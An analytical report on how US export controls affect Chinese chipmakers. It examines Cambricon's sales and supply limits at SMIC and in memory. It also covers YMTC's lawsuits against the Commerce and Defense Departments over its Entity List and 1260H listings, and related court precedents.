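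Beijing's pressure is easier to see from the summer of 2025. Washington moved that summer to let H20 sales resume, which should have hurt Cambricon if US restrictions were all that kept its customers from buying Nvidia chips. Cambricon's sales held steady, at 1.77 billion yuan in the second quarter, 1.73 billion in the third and 1.89 billion in the fourth. Chinese officials were urging large buyers to rely less on Nvidia during those months. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Nvidia was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in its next quarter. Because both governments were discouraging the trade, sales figures cannot show how much each contributed.

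Cambricon's products help explain why it got so much of the business. In the first nine months of 2025, its revenue was several times that of other Chinese AI-chip start-ups, and nearly ten times that of some, according to TrendForce. All of them faced the same demand and policies. Cambricon's cost per unit nearly doubled in 2025 while its margin barely moved, which suggests that it was selling larger, more capable chips and not just charging more for scarce ones. Low factory yields may also have added to the cost.

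Cambricon's lead over its rivals is now widening more slowly. Its revenue grew by 107 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while its competitor MetaX expected growth of 106 to 151 percent. Hygon, a larger Chinese processor company, grew by 58 percent. Similar growth at several companies suggests shared causes, mainly domestic demand and the absence of Nvidia.

Foreign companies can legally buy Cambricon's chips, but in 2025 its revenue from outside mainland China was 67,082 yuan, about the price of a single chip. Foreign buyers may be wary of a listed supplier, and Cambricon has had too few chips even for customers at home. Still, it has yet to show that it can win business where customers are free to choose Nvidia. The surge probably happened because Chinese demand and the shortage of Nvidia chips created a market, and Cambricon had a usable product ready before most of its domestic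 rivals. American chip controls therefore helped bring Cambricon customers, but the Entity Listing limited what it could deliver to them.

### What still limits Cambricon

Bloomberg put the yield of Cambricon's largest chips, the share that work as intended, at about 20 percent. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography, so it must print the finest patterns in several passes, each of which adds cost and chances for error. Defects reduce the yield of large chips most because each one can ruin a bigger piece of the wafer. If a wafer has room for 60 of these chips, a 20 percent yield gives 12 good ones, and 300,000 good chips would take 25,000 wafers. At a 60 percent yield, they would take about 8,300. SMIC can recover some of the loss if Cambricon sells imperfect chips as slower models.

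SMIC also has little spare capacity. Its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and its co-chief executive said new equipment often takes 16 to 24 months to arrive. An analyst told 经济观察报 that Chinese foundries had already allocated nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. A supplier to the industry expected Huawei to deliver the most Chinese AI chips that year, followed by Alibaba, and the other companies to share the rest.

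The US foundry rule of November 2026 lengthens the queue for SMIC's capacity. It restricts Chinese designers that could still use foreign foundries, and several are turning to domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Cambricon had already been under footnote 4 restrictions for four years, so the rule may affect it mainly by sending its competitors to SMIC. The rule also limits Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which should increase demand for domestic chips, though Cambricon may be unable to meet it.

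The analyst quoted by 经济观察报 considered memory a tighter bottleneck than advanced manufacturing, because Nvidia and foreign cloud companies had reserved nearly all of the foreign makers' 2027 capacity for HBM3E, one generation of this memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Cambricon will probably have to compete with Huawei for that Chinese memory.

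Supply already appears to be holding back sales. Morgan Stanley found that Cambricon's deliveries had fallen short of expectations, possibly because of slow growth in production capacity and the supply of memory, according to 财新网's *寒武纪上半年净利润同比翻倍 营收增速逐季放缓* (2026). The company's inventory grew from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.67 billion in September 2026, more than its revenue for the first nine months. Raw materials accounted for most of the increase in 2025, which is consistent with a company buying the parts it can get while it waits for others. Cambricon could have to write off part of the stockpile if demand weakens or newer chips overtake its designs.

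Software is a less immediate limit. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a rival chip needs its own tools to run their work. By mid-2026 Cambricon had spent 2.7 billion yuan on such software, compared with 3.24 billion on its data-centre chips. It now supports leading Chinese models, some from the day of release. Same-day support no longer distinguishes it from other Chinese chipmakers, more than ten of which supported a new SenseTime model on its release day in November 2026. Training a large model is harder than running a finished one and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Cambricon reports progress in large-scale training, but Chinese accelerators are still used mostly to run and adjust existing models.

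Cambricon is targeting at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue from 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). If it takes in about 13 billion in 2026, it will need to average more than 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. That would require far more wafers and memory than it gets today.

### Shanghai Micro Electronics, PXW and the Institute of Computing Technology

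Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's best-known hope for replacing foreign lithography machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed it without footnote 4, so foreign companies could still sell it parts with little American content. In December 2023 one of its shareholders announced that SMEE had developed a 28-nanometre machine, then removed the claim. Even a working prototype would be far from a machine that a factory can run day and night. YMTC still buys its lithography machines abroad, which suggests that SMEE's machines had not matched foreign ones for large-scale production by late 2026.

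PXW Semiconductor is a chip manufacturer in Shenzhen. BIS feared that PXW might pass goods to a listed party but did not name that party. Bloomberg had reported in October 2022 that a former Huawei executive ran PXW and that Huawei might buy most of its output, so Huawei is the obvious candidate. Like YMTC, PXW could keep buying many foreign tools until the December 2024 rules. How many chips it makes, and for whom, remains unconfirmed.

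Cambricon grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, where its founder and chairman, Chen Tianshi, was a researcher. He set up the company in March 2016 with Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan Asset Management, according to 寒武纪's *财务报表附注* (2025). Zhongke Suanyuan manages the institute's commercial holdings and is still a Cambricon shareholder, and Cambricon's registered office was at the institute's address until 2020. These links are not evidence that Cambricon supplied the military. The institute also received footnote 4, which makes it harder to have experimental chips made abroad. Its researchers have continued to work on processors, and in 2025 they presented QiMeng, a system that uses AI to automate chip design. The institute has no product sales like Cambricon's, so the listing's effect on its research is much harder to measure.

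## The lawsuits, and which agency was sued

YMTC's best-known lawsuit, filed on 5 December 2025, is against the Department of Defense over the 1260H list, that department's separate list of "Chinese military companies". A win would leave all the licence requirements from December 2022 in place. YMTC also sued the Commerce Department that day over the Entity Listing itself, according to the Reuters journalist Scarcella. Two other suits against Commerce, one by YMTC's law firm and one by YMTC, seek only the records behind the listing.

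| | Entity List | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Department of Defense |
| Legal test | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so | The company operates directly or indirectly in the United States, does commercial business, and either has specified ties to the Chinese military or certain state bodies or is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry |
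| Main effect | Suppliers need a licence to send the company items subject to the EAR | The Defense Department may not buy from the company, which also loses access to some other federal money |
| Way off | Unanimous vote of the End-User Review Committee | Removal by the Secretary of Defense, who must revisit the list at least once a year, or a court order |
| Court review | Exempt from ordinary administrative-law review | Ordinary review, with deference on national security |

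Congress created the 1260H list in 2021 as a reporting exercise and added penalties later, as Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case brought by a Chinese drug-services company. Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. It also may not hire a contractor whose lobbyist represents one of them. Much of the damage to listed companies comes from customers and suppliers who would rather avoid a company that the US government has publicly tied to the Chinese military.

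The Entity Listing bars Lam Research from selling YMTC an etching machine without a licence. None of this does, so the Commerce suit matters more to YMTC's factories. But even a complete victory over Commerce would not let YMTC buy American chipmaking tools freely, because the October 2022 and December 2024 controls apply whether or not a company is on the Entity List. YMTC would mainly regain access to ordinary goods and supplies for any production lines below the October 2022 rule's technical limits.

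### Why an Entity Listing is hard to challenge

Companies that object to a US agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export control decisions from this review. YMTC therefore cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a judge whether BIS had enough evidence that YMTC's goods might reach Huawei.

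A listed company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Foreign companies generally need substantial ties to the United States before they can claim a constitutional right to due process. A claim that officials exceeded their powers requires a clear breach of the statute, not just a doubtful judgement, and the statute's wording gives officials wide discretion. Moloney (2025), in a comment for the *Administrative Law Review*, writes that Commerce relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security" and that its listings often lack transparency. She argues that the End-User Review Committee should give listed companies fact-based justifications.

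The case for the exemption is reasonable, and it is strongest before a listing takes effect. The evidence may come from intelligence sources, and a company that learned of a listing in advance could stockpile the goods BIS was about to restrict. These arguments do less to justify withholding the factual case against a company years later.

Scarcella reports that YMTC, in its suit against Commerce, argues that it has a robust compliance programme and that the department has never accused it of violating export control law. Neither point alone would overturn the listing, because a risk of diversion was enough to justify it.

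YMTC has made another argument that fits the narrow grounds for review better. BIS usually writes that the committee (ERC) "determined to add" a company, but in the December 2022 rule it wrote that "the agencies represented on the ERC" had done so. YMTC called this wording anomalous and questioned whether the committee had taken the required majority vote, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says* (2025). If there was no valid vote, YMTC could argue that officials lacked the authority to list it, whatever their evidence. But the wording could be loose drafting, and YMTC would need the voting records to show otherwise.

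Companies ordinarily get off the list by petitioning the committee. YMTC filed a petition in 2024 asking BIS to remove it, after an internal investigation that it said found no violations and no diversion to Huawei or Hikvision. BIS repeatedly requested business records, including sales and technical data, and YMTC said it supplied them. In May 2025 the company followed up with a paper describing its existing safeguards against diversion and others it would accept in return for removal.

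The Defense Department alone could block the petition, and in 2026 it was defending its own listing of YMTC in court. BIS did not add or remove any companies in the first half of that year, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

### The fight over 553 pages

YMTC has to rebut evidence it has not seen, which is a practical weakness in its petition. Its law firm, Husch Blackwell, tried to get that evidence under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, subject to exemptions. On 27 September 2023 the firm asked BIS for the final proposals on YMTC and its Japanese affiliate that went to the committee, with their attachments. It sent similar requests to the committee's member departments. Four passed theirs to BIS, and the Defense Department had not answered a year later.

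BIS found 553 pages and withheld all of them in January 2024, according to Husch Blackwell's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024). BIS cited national security, the secrecy provision of the Export Control Reform Act, the confidentiality of internal deliberations, and personal privacy. Husch Blackwell appealed within the agency, asked about the appeal nine times over the next five months, and sued Commerce on 25 September 2024. BIS then released ten pages in full and 124 in part, followed by seven more. About three-quarters of the pages remained completely withheld.

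In October 2025 Judge John Bates refused to rule for BIS without a trial, as WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) reports. BIS had told him that the information was top secret and that releasing it would gravely damage national security, but had not explained how. He also found that BIS had read the secrecy provision too broadly in seeking to protect anything submitted or obtained in connection with the committee's work on the list. Bates read the law as protecting only information connected with activities similar to those Congress had named, such as licence applications. He noted that Congress had once turned down a request from Commerce to exempt "all information" submitted under an earlier export law.

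The ruling was a setback for BIS, but it did not give YMTC the file. Bates also denied Husch Blackwell's motion and declined to inspect the documents himself at that stage, so BIS could try again with a fuller explanation. Complete disclosure would show YMTC what it has to rebut in its petition, and possibly how the committee voted, but it would not take the company off the list.

In September 2025 YMTC and its Japanese affiliate filed a records suit of their own, after BIS failed to answer new requests they had made in August. They claimed that the proposals to list them contained inaccurate or misleading information from competitors, received directly or indirectly. Export Compliance Daily reports no evidence for the claim. The top-secret material that BIS described suggests that at least part of the file was intelligence, though the file could also have included tips from industry.

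### YMTC against the Department of Defense

According to the complaint described in Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Sues Pentagon Over Military Designation* (2025), the Defense Department put YMTC on the 1260H list on 31 January 2024 and again on 7 January 2025, both times without notice or a chance to respond. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker sues Pentagon* reports that YMTC said its lawyers spent more than ten months trying to learn the department's reasons and offer evidence against them before it sued.

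The dispute is partly about YMTC's ties to the Chinese state. According to Scarcella, YMTC said the department had used outdated and inaccurate information to conclude that the company was affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. YMTC denied any ties to the military and said its commercial-grade chips did not meet military specifications. It also said it had lost business with American partners because of the listing.

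The two sides also disagree about what the chips can be used for. In a filing reported in April 2026, YMTC argued that the department lacked evidence because the company designed its products solely for civilian commercial and industrial use (Law360, *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense et al*, 2026). The department answered in May that it had "substantial" evidence because the products have military applications (Lyskawa, *DOD Says Chipmaker Belongs On Chinese Military List*, 2026).

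Both descriptions can be accurate, because a memory chip designed for a laptop can also store data in a military computer. If possible military use is enough to justify a listing, the department could list almost any Chinese maker of general-purpose electronics, but it could rarely list a company whose chips pass through distributors and device makers if it has to prove actual military sales.

The department's position looked unsettled in early 2026. On 13 February it released a new version of the list, which the Federal Register took down about an hour later at the department's request. Pan and Dey of Reuters reported that this version left out the memory maker CXMT. Whether it also left out YMTC is unconfirmed. The version published on 8 June included both companies among its 188 entities, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). CXMT sued the department on 28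 August, arguing that its designation was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process.

YMTC's case began as a challenge to its January 2025 designation. The company could win that challenge and still lose a case about its June 2026 designation, because amendments that Congress passed in December 2024 made new listings easier to defend. Under the old law, affiliation with the industry ministry could make a company a "military-civil fusion contributor", but in 2025 one judge read that law as also requiring proof that the company contributed to China's defence industry. Under the amended law, affiliation alone is enough for a company doing commercial business in the United States, and "affiliated" means only "in close formal or informal association".

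### How other companies have fared

Four earlier cases give some idea of how YMTC's case might go. Chinese companies have done best when the department got its facts wrong or relied on facts that proved little. In March 2021 a judge blocked the designation of the phone maker Xiaomi under an older military-company law. The department had relied mainly on a state-backed award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI, which the judge found did not show the military ties the law required. Two months later, the department agreed to drop the designation.

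WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction on 7 August 2026 because Boasberg found that all three reasons for its listing probably rested on misreadings. The department had written that a fund run by a state aviation company owned 5.32 percent of WuXi, but its sources showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund's portfolio. WuXi calculated that the fund's shares were worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of the company, and that a 5.32 percent stake would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

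The other two reasons came from a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The department treated WuXi as a research partner of universities and a hospital linked to China's defence establishment, but the table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as outside laboratories. The same table named the University of Michigan as the applicant for one of the studies, and Boasberg wrote that the department's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

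YMTC may not find errors as plain as these. The national chip fund, which China's industry ministry helped set up, owns about 23 percent of YMTC's parent, a far more substantial link than WuXi's 0.001 percent. But a judge could consider that link only if the department relied on it when making the listing.

The case of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, is a worse sign for YMTC. The department first listed Hesai for an alleged affiliation with the same industry ministry. While Hesai's lawsuit was pending, the department removed the company and immediately relisted it on four grounds: the original ministry affiliation, government assistance, links to a military-civil fusion zone and advertising on military procurement platforms. It also found separately that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry.

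In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the department's new decision in July 2025 because he found substantial evidence for it. Hesai had objected that the department's reading of the law would let it call almost any commercial company in China a military one. YMTC can make the same objection, and the Hesai ruling does not bind the other judges of that court, including YMTC's. Hesai has appealed.

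On 14 August 2026 the appeals court above these judges ruled in a case brought by the drone maker DJI, and its decision binds YMTC's judge. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, sent part of the case back because the lower court had upheld the listing for reasons the department had never publicly given. The department had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The lower court had relied instead on arguments from government lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the department's report.

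If the department blacked out the same part of its report on YMTC, its lawyers cannot replace the missing explanation with arguments about military applications unless they show that the department relied on those applications when it made the listing. But the appeals court left DJI on the list and allowed the lower court to examine the classified explanation. YMTC could therefore win on the same point and still lose because of classified evidence it may never see.

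The appeals court rejected DJI's other arguments, which hurts YMTC. It accepted a news article as sufficient evidence that DJI received state assistance through its recognition as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", so the department does not need much evidence to win. It also held that DJI had no due process right to advance notice, because the listing had not broadly shut it out of its business. YMTC would struggle to show that it had been shut out, because it is now the world's third-largest NAND maker. It may have one argument left, based on automatic exclusion from government contracts, which DJI failed to develop and the court did not decide.

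The June 2026 relisting should not by itself end YMTC's case. DJI was also on the June list, and the appeals court still decided its challenge to the January 2025 designation, partly because each year's listing may separately damage a company's reputation. The court left open whether the government could later show that the new list had made the old dispute irrelevant.

YMTC's best chance is probably to show that the Defense Department misread a source or failed to give a reason the law required. That could get YMTC a new decision, but the department could then list the company again on better grounds, as it did with Hesai.
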